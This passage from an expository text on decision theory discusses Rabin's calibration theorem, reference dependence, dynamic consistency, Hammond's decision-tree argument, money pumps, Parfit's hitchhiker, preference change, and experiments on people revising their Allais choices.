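Each successive $100 loss lowers the person's utility by more than the last. After losing $100, the person would still refuse the bet, so losing a second $100 must lower utility at least as much as gaining $110 would raise it. That gain would restore the first $100, so if the first loss lowers utility by one unit, the second lowers it by at least one unit too. After two losses, a gain of $110 would restore the whole second $100 and the lowest $10 of the first, which is worth at least a tenth of a unit. The third loss therefore lowers utility by at least 1.1 units. Every later loss lowers utility by at least as much as the previous loss plus a tenth of the loss before that.

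| Step | Most that the next $110 gained can add | Least that the next $100 lost can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 2.03 |
| Total for all ten steps | 6.76 | 14.20 |

Losing $1,000 therefore lowers utility by more than 14 units, while no prize can raise it by more than 11. Cox and Sadiraj give a simpler proof in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*. It compares the value of an extra dollar at points $210 apart and reaches the same result for losses of $1,680 or more.

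A similar implication holds even if the person would refuse the small bet only up to a certain level of wealth. Someone with $290,000 who would refuse it at any wealth up to $300,000 must also refuse an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining $160 billion, according to Rabin's figures, reproduced in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (Cox and Sadiraj, 2001).

The functions the agent has considered so far don't have this problem, because they imply accepting the small bet at ordinary levels of wealth. An agent with logarithmic utility accepts it once it has more than $1,100, and one with utility −1/w once it has more than $2,200. Refusing it with $50,000 would take a far more cautious power function, with r at about 45 instead of 1 or 2. An agent with that function would also refuse an even chance of losing $800 or winning a prize, however large the prize. So if we consider only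 power functions, refusing the small bet at a single wealth level of $50,000 is enough to produce an absurd result.

Someone who has seen this derivation can give up their refusal of the small bet. The bet gains $5 on average and risks one five-hundredth of a $50,000 fortune, so the refusal may be a habit that they wouldn't defend on reflection. Cox and Sadiraj also mention that Palacios-Huerta, Serrano and Volij dispute whether people have the preference that Rabin assumes. Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, considers it empirically convincing. He thinks that most people, at all common levels of wealth, refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11.

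Observing that rich and poor people all refuse the bet doesn't show that one person would refuse it whether rich or poor. The theorem depends on this further assumption, which Wakker states explicitly and finds plausible. An agent can ask itself directly whether it would still refuse the bet with ten times its present wealth.

### Gains and losses as outcomes

Cox and Sadiraj accept the refusal of the small bet but question what counts as an outcome. The axioms of expected utility theory don't specify whether prizes are amounts of final wealth or amounts gained and lost. If utility depends only on gains and losses, refusing the bet at one level of wealth is the same preference as refusing it at another, so refusals at additional wealth levels put no further constraint on the utility function.

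In their example, the utility of a gain of y dollars is y to the power 0.9, and the utility of a loss is almost proportional to its size. At any level of wealth, this agent demands a prize of about $149 before risking $100 on a fair coin, so it refuses a prize of $110. It would risk $1,000 for a prize of about $1,920, which is cautious but not absurd.

The drawback is that the agent's choices now depend on how someone presents the same final amounts. Suppose the agent receives $1,000 and then hears about the bet. It refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. But if it has to choose at the start between the same final amounts, $1,000 for certain or an even chance of $900 or $1,110, it takes the gamble. Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, defends expected utility theory much as Cox and Sadiraj do. But he points out that a separate preference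 for each level of wealth doesn't determine what such an agent will do if the money arrives in two stages and it can change its mind.

Wakker therefore denies that this defends expected utility. He identifies it with reference dependence, a central part of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose. In prospect theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly. Someone who weighs each dollar lost twice as much as each dollar gained will refuse to risk $100 to win $110 at every level of wealth, but will risk $1,000 to win anything above $2,000. Wakker thinks reference dependence correctly explains what people do, but adds that theorists usually don't regard it as rational.

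This dispute again depends on how outcomes are described. An agent that cares about gains and losses in themselves, apart from its final wealth, can include them in its outcomes and still maximise expected utility. It should then stand by both choices about the $1,000 when it compares them. If it doesn't, it cares about final wealth after all, and Rabin's theorem applies.

Cox and Sadiraj themselves derive another odd implication of utility for gains alone. An agent's wealth can't affect how much it puts into a risky investment, so a billionaire with this utility function would invest the same sum as a student. They call this implausible and propose a function that takes starting wealth and the amount gained or lost as separate inputs. This lets an agent take more risk as it becomes richer, but the agent can still choose differently when it would reach the same final wealth from a different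 starting point.

The absurdity also returns if the agent is equally cautious about gains. Suppose it always prefers any certain prize above $100 to an even chance of $100 less or $110 more. Cox and Sadiraj prove that it must then prefer $6,000 for certain to an even chance of $4,000 or any larger sum, however large, even if its utility depends only on gains. They derive a similar result for prospect theory from a stronger assumption, that people prefer the certain prize to an even chance of $75 less or $110 more. Wakker answers that people aren't that cautious.

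In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, Rubinstein (2006) questions whether an absurd conclusion is a reason to abandon a theory. He constructs a parallel case about time, in which Adam always prefers one apple today to two tomorrow if he has none today. Adam will also always give up an apple tomorrow to get a second one today. If he is due one apple on each of the next two days, he will move the later apple forward a day and then exchange both for a single apple now. By repeating such exchanges, he would give up an apple a day from day 18 until the end of his life to get one apple immediately. Rubinstein doubts that any set of assumptions avoids absurd results in circumstances far from those that suggested the assumptions.

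That is a good reason for an economist to keep using a model of limited scope, but it is less helpful to an agent that wants a utility function to guide all its choices among amounts of money. If the agent sets the function aside whenever it dislikes the result, it needs another way to choose in those cases, and the function no longer describes its preferences there.

### Whether another decision rule helps

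Changing the decision rule can separate caution about small bets from caution about large ones. Under Buchak's rule with linear utility and r(p) = p², an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 is worth −100 + 0.25 × 210, or −$47.50, at every level of wealth. The agent refuses this bet but will risk $1,000 on a fair coin for any prize above $3,000.

Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, weaken this escape by showing that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to decision theories well beyond expected utility. Their later paper, *Calibration Results for Incomplete Preferences*, describes that result as covering almost all such theories that satisfy a technical smoothness condition.

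Buchak's rule also gives a different answer if the agent is unsure about the rest of its wealth, much as unrelated uncertainty removed the Allais choices in Thoma and Weisberg's objection. Suppose the agent's job, house and investments could leave it with any of twenty equally likely levels of wealth, each more than $210 from the next. Adding the small bet then raises the value of its prospects by about $2.40, so it should accept. With ten such levels, the bet lowers that value by 25 cents, so it should still refuse.

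## Consistency between plans and later choices

An agent that chooses a strategy for the coin game decides in advance what to stake on the tenth toss, but by then it may want something else. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later point, it still prefers to carry out the plan it preferred at the start. Suppose an agent plans to stake everything on every toss and wins the first nine. It now has $51,200, and its plan is to stake all of it on the tenth. If it would rather keep the money, it is dynamically inconsistent.

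An agent that maximises expected utility is dynamically consistent as long as its utility function stays the same and it updates its probabilities in the ordinary way. The expected utility of any plan for the game is

0.6 × EU(plan after heads) + 0.4 × EU(plan after tails).

Changing what the agent will do if the first toss lands heads affects only the first term. The continuation that was best at the start is therefore still best after heads, and an agent with linear utility should stake the $51,200. Decision rules that reject the sure-thing principle don't split a plan's value into separate terms like this. An agent that follows such a rule can abandon its plan even when it has learned nothing the plan hadn't allowed for.

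### Allais's second choice in two stages

In Allais's second choice, most people would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, describes a two-stage version adapted from the economist Mark Machina. The agent draws one of 100 numbered tickets and learns only whether the number is above 11. If it is, which happens 89% of the time, the agent gets nothing. Otherwise, the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million unless the ticket is number 1, which gives it a 10/11 probability of success.

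Planning to gamble gives a 10% chance of $5 million overall, and planning to take the certain prize gives an 11% chance of $1 million. Thoma's character Frieda has the common preferences, so at the start she prefers the plan to gamble. But she also prefers $1 million for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, so if she reaches the second stage, she takes the million. By then she has learned only that her ticket is between 1 and 11, and her plan already applied only to those tickets.

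Other people with Allais's preferences would still want to gamble at the second stage, so they are inconsistent in his first choice instead, where tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million. They plan to take the certain million, but switch to the gamble if they learn that their number is 11 or below. For example, the agent we considered earlier, with Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, values the certain million at 1 and the gamble at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, at the second stage. Both of Allais's choices have the same second stage, so anyone with these preferences who ignores the earlier draw at that stage must abandon one of the two plans.

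This agent would also turn down free information. If it has to make the first choice knowing nothing about its ticket, it takes the certain million, which it values at 1. If someone offers to tell it beforehand whether the number is above 11, it can foresee that it might then gamble, so it values listening at only 0.9901. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the rejection of free information among the standard worries about theories that give up the sure-thing principle.

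### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Suppose Frieda can pay $100 at the start to commit herself to the gamble. Whether she pays depends on how she takes her later choices into account.

A naive agent assumes it will carry out the plan it now prefers. A naive Frieda sees no reason to pay the $100 and takes the million if she gets the chance. This costs her nothing here, but a trader could exploit her. If she holds a ticket that pays $1 million for any number up to 11, she will pay $100 to exchange it for one that pays $5 million for numbers 2 to 11. If she then learns that her number is 11 or below, she will pay another $100 to change back.

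A sophisticated agent predicts what it will prefer later and chooses the best plan that it expects to follow. A sophisticated Frieda knows that she would take the million, so she pays $100 to prevent it. A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out even if it would choose differently when the time comes. A resolute Frieda pays nothing and gambles as planned.

| Frieda's course of action | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
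|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: pay nothing, take the certain prize | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Sophisticated: pay $100 to commit to the gamble | −$100 | $4,999,900 | −$100 |
| Resolute: pay nothing, gamble anyway | $0 | $5,000,000 | $0 |

The sophisticated Frieda ends up $100 poorer than the resolute Frieda whichever ticket she draws. Thoma considers this a stronger objection than the one about the abandoned plan, because it compares only final outcomes and doesn't depend on how anyone feels about gambles.

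The three kinds of agent also behave differently in the coin game. For example, an agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² might compare staking 10% at every remaining toss with stopping at once. For each dollar it has, it values carrying on at $1.01 with ten tosses left, slightly above $1 with nine left, and 99 cents with eight left.

| Agent | What it does | Value to the agent at the start |
|---|---|---|
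| Naive | Stakes 10% twice, then stops | $96.55 |
| Sophisticated | Never bets | $100 |
| Resolute | Stakes 10% at all ten tosses | $101.22 |

The sophisticated agent never bets because it knows it would refuse the tenth bet. That makes the ninth bet the last one, so it would refuse that too, and so on back to the first. The naive agent does worst because it takes the risk of the early bets and then refuses the later ones that made them worth taking.

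### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that an agent can avoid such conflicts only by accepting the independence axiom. Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, summarises the argument, which concerns decision trees, diagrams that branch wherever the agent chooses or chance intervenes. It has three premises:

1. The consequences premise: if two trees allow the agent to achieve the same consequences, it should end up choosing the same consequences in both.
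2. The fresh-start premise: at each point in a tree, the agent should choose as it would if the rest of the tree were a new problem.
3. The domain premise: the agent must have an acceptable way to behave in every finite tree, provided that every chance branch has a positive probability.

Suppose an agent would choose lottery A over lottery B, and that in a decision tree, chance first determines whether the agent gets this choice or receives lottery C. By the fresh-start premise, the agent will still choose A if it reaches the choice, so at the start it faces a mixture of A and C. Now suppose the agent instead makes a single choice at the start between that mixture and the same mixture with B in place of A. It can achieve the same consequences as in the tree, so by the consequences premise it must choose the mixture of A and C. Its preference for A over B therefore holds when both are mixed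 with C, as the independence axiom requires. The domain premise ensures that the agent can't avoid the argument by having no view about one of the trees.

Similar reasoning about decision trees that contain only choices shows that the agent's preference ranking must be complete and transitive. If we also assume continuity, the agent must maximise expected utility.

In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) presents the argument as a way to avoid mistakes an agent could have foreseen. He borrows an example that Savage used to explain why he had changed his own answers to Allais's choices. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which brings the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. He then realises that if he already had the car, he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio.

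The car buyer knows which of his answers is wrong as soon as he compares them, but Frieda may compare hers and still endorse both. She makes one choice while she still faces an 89% chance of getting nothing, and the other after she has escaped that risk. Hammond himself grants that such results "do not really justify Bayesian rationality", and concludes that critics of expected utility should explain how to make a series of decisions.

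### Rejecting a premise

Machina explains it by rejecting the fresh-start premise. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. The coin favours her daughter. If the mother treated the choice as a new problem after every toss, she would have to keep tossing and would never hand over the treat. She can reasonably say that her son has already had a fair chance. Machina thinks Frieda can say something similar at the second stage. The risk of getting nothing is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it still affects what she prefers.

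The philosopher Edward McClennen also rejects the fresh-start premise but recommends resolute choice. On his account, Frieda might prefer the certain million if she considered only what lies ahead, but she gambles because that was her plan. On Machina's account, she has no such conflict, because her preference at the second stage already takes the earlier risk into account.

Defenders of sophisticated choice keep the fresh-start premise and give up the consequences premise. According to Thoma, Teddy Seidenfeld replies that a sophisticated Frieda has done nothing wrong by paying $100, because gambling without a commitment was never an option for her. Thoma responds that it was not an option only because Frieda insists on acting on her latest preference, and that this insistence needs a defence.

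According to Thoma, Hammond's argument fails because no single account of an agent's ends supports both disputed premises. If Frieda's preferences among the gambles still open to her determine her ends, she should take the million, and she does not fail by departing from her original plan. If her preferences among the gambles she faced at the start determine her ends, she should carry out the plan, and the fresh-start premise is wrong.

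Thoma also considers the view that only outcomes matter. An agent that cares only about cookies may have to choose between keeping 40 cookies and risking them on a coin toss for 100, and it is hard to say which choice serves its desire better. If rationality permits either choice, Frieda may gamble at the second stage even though she would rather not. She can then avoid wasting $100 without giving up her Allais preferences.

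Buchak can use a similar defence. According to Thoma, Buchak holds that agents value gambles only as means to good outcomes, and that rationality leaves them some freedom in how cautiously they pursue those outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that defenders of rival theories can answer arguments like Hammond's by denying either that their theory has the alleged fault or that it is a fault. An agent that follows Buchak's rule can do either. If it is resolute, it carries out its plan and loses nothing. If it is sophisticated, it can reply that its utilities, beliefs and attitude to risk are the same at both stages and only the gamble has changed, so paying to restrict its later choice is like paying for any other protection. The second answer is weaker because the agent is protecting itself against its own choice, and would be richer if it didn't make that choice.

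### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent is willing to make, that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory. An agent can often avoid the loss by looking ahead and refusing the first trade, so a convincing money pump has to work even against an agent that looks ahead.

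Herb, the investor with circular preferences, is vulnerable to one. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. He owns Fiat shares, and a trader makes him up to three offers:

1. Herb can pay $1 to end the trading and keep his Fiat shares.
2. If he doesn't pay, he can exchange them for Renault shares, which also ends the trading.
3. If he refuses that as well, he can exchange them for Volkswagen shares.

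Herb reasons backwards from the third offer. He would accept it, because he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat. If he refuses the second offer, he will end up with Volkswagen, so he would accept Renault. If he refuses the first offer, he will end up with Renault, so he pays $1 to keep Fiat. He could have kept the same shares for nothing by refusing all three offers.

The argument assumes that Herb acts on his current preference at every point. A resolute agent could refuse all three offers, although Herb's circular preferences give him no best plan to stick to. Frieda's $100 payment has the same structure, but she could easily avoid it by being resolute.

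Some writers on advanced AI claim that theorems prove any agent must either maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation. Elliott Thornley argues in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that no theorem proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, does not address whether an agent that violates its axioms will incur losses. Showing that a violation leads to a loss requires further premises about how the agent chooses over time.

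Thornley concentrates on completeness. The person described earlier has no preference between careers in the army and the church, but prefers a better army post, which pays $500 more, to the original one. This person might give up the better army post for the church and then give up the church for the original post, ending $500 worse off. They can prevent this by never taking an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Having turned down the better army post, they refuse the original one and keep their incomplete preferences.

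The rule requires memory, because whether this person may swap the church for the original army post depends on what they turned down earlier. They therefore also reject Hammond's fresh-start premise, which is the main point of disagreement here too. Thornley is right that the representation theorems don't establish the premise. But an agent can't follow his rule, and may still lose the $500, if it forgets its past offers or if someone who doesn't know about them makes its later choices.

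### Parfit's hitchhiker

Even an agent that satisfies every axiom can benefit from a plan that it won't want to carry out. In an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), someone whose car has broken down in a desert promises a passing driver a reward for a lift home. The stranded person can't deceive anyone and will have no selfish reason to pay once home. If the driver can see this, the driver will leave them behind.

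Let one dollar be worth one unit of utility, rescue be worth 1,000,000 and the reward be $1,000. Suppose the driver correctly predicts whether a passenger will pay 99% of the time, and stops only for those expected to pay. The expected utilities are

payer: 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010

non-payer: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000.

On arrival, however, anyone who maximises expected utility in the ordinary way compares 999,000 with 1,000,000 and keeps the money. This is consistent with Hammond's result, because chance in his trees doesn't depend on what the agent is going to do, whereas the driver's choice does. Hammond notes a related difficulty in games, where changing one player's options can change what the other players expect and therefore how they act.

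The stranded agent could solve its problem by revising its utility function to fit the strategy of paying. If breaking a promise comes to lower its utility by more than 1,000 units, it will want to pay when it arrives. A resolution to pay would also work. McClennen holds that the agent can simply carry out the plan it judged best at the start. The philosopher David Gauthier adds the condition that carrying out the plan must leave the agent better off than if it had never adopted it. Surviving and paying $1,000 is better than dying in the desert, so the plan meets this condition.

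Thoma's defence of resolute choice supports the hitchhiker's payment less well than it supports Frieda's gamble. Frieda acts only against a preference between gambles, whereas the hitchhiker gives up $1,000 knowing for certain that the payment will bring nothing more in return. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter could permit Frieda's gamble and still call the payment irrational.

The agent could also adopt updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows it chooses a policy that fixes an act for every situation it might observe. It judges policies by the probabilities it had before observing anything, so even after it has arrived, it pays because it still compares 989,010 with 10,000.

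The three approaches come apart if we change the details:

| Situation | Dislikes breaking promises | Resolute, on Gauthier's condition | Chose a policy in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver asks for a promise | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| No promise is possible, but the driver can read intentions | Would not pay | Pays | Pays |
| The passenger is unconscious, and the driver predicts from past behaviour | Would not pay | Would not pay | Pays |
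| After hearing a promise, the driver reveals that the lift was free to anyone | Pays | Does not pay | Does not pay |

The passenger in the second row makes no promise, so a dislike of breaking promises has no effect. The passenger in the third row has had no chance to form a resolution. In the last row, the plan to pay made no difference to the rescue. Gauthier's agent would have been $1,000 richer without the plan, so it keeps its money. The updateless agent also keeps its money, because its best policy is to pay only drivers whose decision depended on payment. The agent that dislikes breaking promises still pays, because its new desire is about promises, not rescue.

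Choosing policies in advance can require strange payments. In an example from Vladimir Nesov, someone tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it had landed heads, they would have given the agent $10,000, but only if they had predicted that it would pay after tails. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays after seeing tails, although it knows it will get nothing in return. Like Machina's Frieda, it gives weight to possibilities that it knows didn't happen. It therefore rejects the fresh-start premise, and Hammond's argument gives it no reason to accept the independence axiom. Under proposals of this kind, the agent usually maximises expected utility over policies, but that rule needs some other justification.

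### Judging a change of preferences

When the hitchhiker acquires a dislike of breaking promises, its desires change, rather than just its description of what it wanted all along. We then need to know which of its utility functions we should use to judge whether the change was a good idea.

The change is worth 979,010 units by the old function to someone already stranded, but it may leave everyone else worse off. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of being stranded, and the new desire will make them keep 50 other promises that they would have gained an average of $300 by breaking. The expected benefit is about $9,790 and the cost is $15,000. A resolution limited to this one rescue would avoid that cost, provided the agent can keep it.

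This description of the choice assumes, as Strohmaier and Messerli do in *Preference Change*, that preferences are mental states. If preferences only summarise choices, acquiring a desire to pay and resolving to pay are the same change whenever they lead to the same behaviour. Strohmaier and Messerli also distinguish changes in what someone fundamentally wants from changes that come from learning new facts. The hitchhiker learns nothing new about money or promises, so the change is a fundamental one.

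An agent can reject a change to its utility function beforehand and approve of it afterward. Suppose an agent that really values every dollar equally could take a pill before the ten-toss game that made its utility logarithmic. By its present function, the pill would lower the value of the game from 619 to 148, so it should refuse. If it took the pill, it would reject the all-in strategy and be glad it had changed. This later approval doesn't give it a reason to take the pill now.

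*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives harder examples from ordinary life. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel that would meet her present literary standards. She would regret writing it, because doing so would raise those standards, but she would also regret not writing it. Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his future pension to charity, knowing that in retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. Like the sophisticated Frieda, he can restrict his later choice, but he expects his values to change, whereas hers stay the same.

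When a choice may change a person's values, Pettigrew proposes judging it by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. His character Aneri is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Conservation suits her present values better, but police work would gradually change those values until it suited her slightly better than conservation does now. Suppose conservation is worth 8 to her at every stage, while police work is worth 4 by her present values and 8.4 by the values it would give her. If her past selves get no weight, she should join the police only if her future self gets more than about 91% of the weight.

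This calculation requires a common scale for the values of different selves. The representation theorems don't provide one because they leave the unit and zero point of each utility function free, so we can't use them to compare a loss of 471 linear units with whatever the agent gains by acquiring logarithmic tastes. Pettigrew discusses several ways to set a common scale. Without one, we can't use the weighted average to decide whether the agent should take the pill.

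Consistency alone doesn't determine which preference someone should revise. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that a threatened inconsistency can prompt someone to change their preferences. Their character Logan realises that he prefers Melville to Shakespeare and Shakespeare to Goethe, and this may lead him to prefer Melville to Goethe. But if he had previously preferred Goethe to Melville, he could restore transitivity by reversing any one of the three preferences.

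An agent's present values sometimes give it a reason to change its desires. In Pettigrew's example, Giang cares about seriousness and sees no point in frivolity, yet he wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and he could come to do so by spending time with a friend who does. An agent with linear utility for money might similarly wish it cared less about a 0.6% chance of $102,400. If that wish is strong enough, taking the pill could be best by its present values. But those values would then include something besides dollars, so linear utility for money was never its whole utility function.

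## What people revise when they are shown a conflict

In May 1952 Savage presented his axioms at a symposium in Paris. Over lunch Allais asked him to choose within two pairs of gambles, and Savage's answers violated the sure-thing principle. Two years later, in *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage wrote that he had since reversed one of those preferences and that in doing so he had "corrected an error". Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) reconstruct his reasoning in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*.

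### Savage's reversal

These were Allais's two choices from earlier, which he described by their probabilities. Savage preferred the certain fortune (Gamble 1) to Gamble 2, and a 10% chance of the larger prize (Gamble 4) to an 11% chance of the smaller one (Gamble 3). Savage later represented all four gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets and prizes in dollars.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
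|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

He then reasoned as follows:

1. If he draws one of tickets 12 to 100, it makes no difference which gamble he chose from either pair.
2. He can therefore consider only tickets 1 to 11, where the two pairs are identical.
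3. In both pairs, he has to decide whether he would exchange a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2.5 million.
4. He would rather keep the gift.
5. He therefore prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, as before, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, which reverses his earlier answer.

The fourth step is a matter of taste, and it determines which preference to revise. Someone who would take the 10-to-1 chance should keep preferring Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. An agent with $100 and logarithmic utility should make this switch, whereas one with utility −1/w should keep the gift, as Savage did.

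Savage also had to assume that it doesn't matter which tickets win. Suppose we move Gamble 4's winning tickets from 2–11 to 91–100. Gamble 4 still has a 10% chance of $2.5 million, but Gambles 3 and 4 now differ on 21 tickets. If the agent draws one of those, Gamble 3 gives it a 52% chance of $500,000 and Gamble 4 a 48% chance of $2.5 million. Many people who would keep the gift in Savage's table would choose Gamble 4 here. If they agree that both arrangements of the tickets describe the same gambles, they have another conflict, and they could resolve it by taking the 10-to-1 chance instead of the gift.

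### Broome's doubt about reasoning

John Broome doubts that accepting an axiom is enough to let someone reason their way to obeying it, though decision theorists often write as though it is. On his account, reasoning starts from attitudes a person already has and produces a new one by a rule that seems right to them. For example, someone might think, "Rather x than y, and y is just as good as z, so rather x than z." But someone who starts from the belief that rationality requires them to prefer x to z may end up only intending to have that preference, and people can't usually create a preference just by intending to. A hypnotist or a pill might create it, but Broome doesn't count that as reasoning.

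Many requirements also forbid certain preferences, as transitivity forbids circular ones. Reasoning, as Broome understands it, can add an attitude but can't remove one.

Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage's reasoning avoids the first difficulty because none of his premises mentions rationality. Assuming he draws one of the first 11 tickets, he prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, and assuming he draws any other ticket, he is indifferent. He might draw one of the first 11, so he prefers Gamble 3 overall. He uses the sure-thing principle as a rule for deriving one preference from others, and never argues that he ought to obey it.

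At that point Savage has two opposite preferences, and he can't remove the old one by reasoning. He said that when he notices that three of his preferences form a circle and compares them, he finds that he no longer holds one of them, if he ever did. Dietrich and colleagues suppose that his preference for Gamble 4 disappeared in the same way, although he admitted that he still felt drawn to it.

Savage's example shows how a decision theorist might persuade someone else, by leading them through the steps instead of telling them that an axiom is rational, but not that an outsider could have identified his error. Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and self-control. They call these choices a person's latent preferences, and treat departures from them as errors by the person's own standards.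 But Savage knew all the prizes and probabilities when he chose Gamble 4, made no slip in reasoning and didn't give in to temptation. He was comparing 10% with 11%, which seem close, and came to trust the ticket table more than that comparison. Another person could follow every step and still trust the comparison more.

Savage's story about the car radio doesn't show which comparison to trust either. He thinks the buyer should consider the $93.85 by itself and ignore the price of the car, but economists who discuss why people turn down small favourable bets often think the opposite, that people are too sensitive to small sums considered by themselves.

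### Reflective equilibrium and Gilboa's test

Savage thought that someone who has tentatively accepted a theory must study the cases where it seems to lead them astray. In each, they must decide by reflection whether to keep their first impression or accept what the theory implies, and he expected deduction to be of little help. This is close to the method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in 1971. Nelson Goodman had earlier described a similar way of justifying rules of logic, in which we change a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change.

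To apply the method to Allais's choices, a person would start with the preferences they are most confident of and look for principles that account for them. The sure-thing principle might fit nearly all of those preferences but conflict with the choice of Gamble 4. The person would then compare what they would lose by giving up the principle with what they would lose by giving up the preference. They might reject the principle because it ignores something they care about, such as the security of a certain fortune, or reject the preference because they can find no reason for it except the way Allais described the gambles. Either change may conflict with their other judgements, so they would have to check it against those too. Philosophers call the equilibrium wide if the person has also considered the best arguments for rival principles, which here would include Allais's.

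The method doesn't guarantee that everyone will reach the same result, and it permits exceptions. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, report the view of Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler that a person may follow a general rule in one case and their own judgement of the details in another, without abandoning either in general. If an agent follows the sure-thing principle in some cases but not others, its preferences are no longer guaranteed to be representable by a utility function.

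Gilboa (2010) turned this kind of reflection into a test of rationality. Behaviour is irrational for a person if they wish to change it after seeing it analysed, and rational otherwise. An agent that goes all in on the coin passes the test if it still wants to after learning that it has a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. So does an agent that stakes 20% and still wants to after learning that it gives up $471 in expected wealth.

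The test applies to each person separately, so the same behaviour can be irrational for one person and rational for another. Allais's choices were irrational for Savage but may be rational for someone who stands by them. If most people stood by them, Gilboa would have evidence that the sure-thing principle isn't a requirement of rationality for most people. Dietrich and colleagues think Savage would have rejected that conclusion, because he considered the principle universal, like a rule of logic. A fallacy is still a fallacy even if most people persist in it. But this reply depends on the principle being like a rule of logic, which Allais denied.

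Gilboa's test also depends on which analysis the person sees. Someone might switch to Gamble 3 after hearing Savage's argument and return to Gamble 4 after hearing Allais's. A person who doesn't understand the analysis also passes the test, because they have no reason to change anything.

Allais hoped for an "experimental definition of rationality". Mongin takes this to mean that an experimenter should find out why subjects choose as they do, use their reasons to identify the rational subjects, and give special weight to the decision rules they endorse. This would reduce the problem of misunderstanding. But the experimenter must be able to recognise a rational subject without checking whether they obey the disputed axiom, or the result would be decided in advance.

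### Arguments for and against the axiom

In an experiment published in 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people choices designed to make them violate the axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, say that this and later work by MacCrimmon suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it. They also criticise the early experiments for small samples, weak or missing incentives and experimenters' influence over the revisions. Someone who discusses an apparent mistake with an expert may change their answer to avoid embarrassment.

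In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put Allais's questions, with imaginary prizes, to 29 people, and 59% gave the answers Allais expected. Those people then read Savage's argument, presented by a fictional Dr S. The others, who had obeyed the axiom, read a defence of Allais's choices by a fictional Dr A. Most people in both groups kept their answers. Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S, but the sample was too small to show that either argument was stronger.

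According to Bayle and colleagues, two much larger recent experiments also found that violations persist after people read Savage's argument. In the first, 147 people chose between gambles for real money, read an argument against their own pattern of choices, and then chose again.

| | Before the arguments | After the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the sure-thing principle | 87 | 86 |
| Violated it | 60 | 61 |

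These totals barely changed because nearly equal numbers of people switched in each direction. Thirty-two of the 60 people who had violated the principle now obeyed it, while 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it now violated it, nearly all by making Allais's choices.

The violations also became less random. At first, Allais's pattern was about as common as its reverse, in which people take the risk in his first choice and play safe in his second. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. Most people who had started with the reverse pattern gave it up, which suggests that it was often a mistake. Allais's pattern persisted more, partly because those who had obeyed the principle had just read a defence of Allais's choices.

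Under Gilboa's test, then, some people's violations of the sure-thing principle were irrational and others' were not. Awkwardly, the test also implies that those who switched to Allais's choices had been irrational when they obeyed the principle.

### Choosing the axiom first

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people about the axioms before showing them any lotteries. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw six axioms presented as rules about coloured circles, each standing for an unknown lottery with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, subjects decided whether to let it determine a later choice or to make that choice themselves.

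Subjects also considered six control rules, each of which reversed an axiom's conclusion. Under the control for transitivity, for example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. If subjects picked rules only to please the experimenter or to save effort, they should have picked the controls about as often as the axioms. They picked the axioms about 85% of the time and the controls about 11%.

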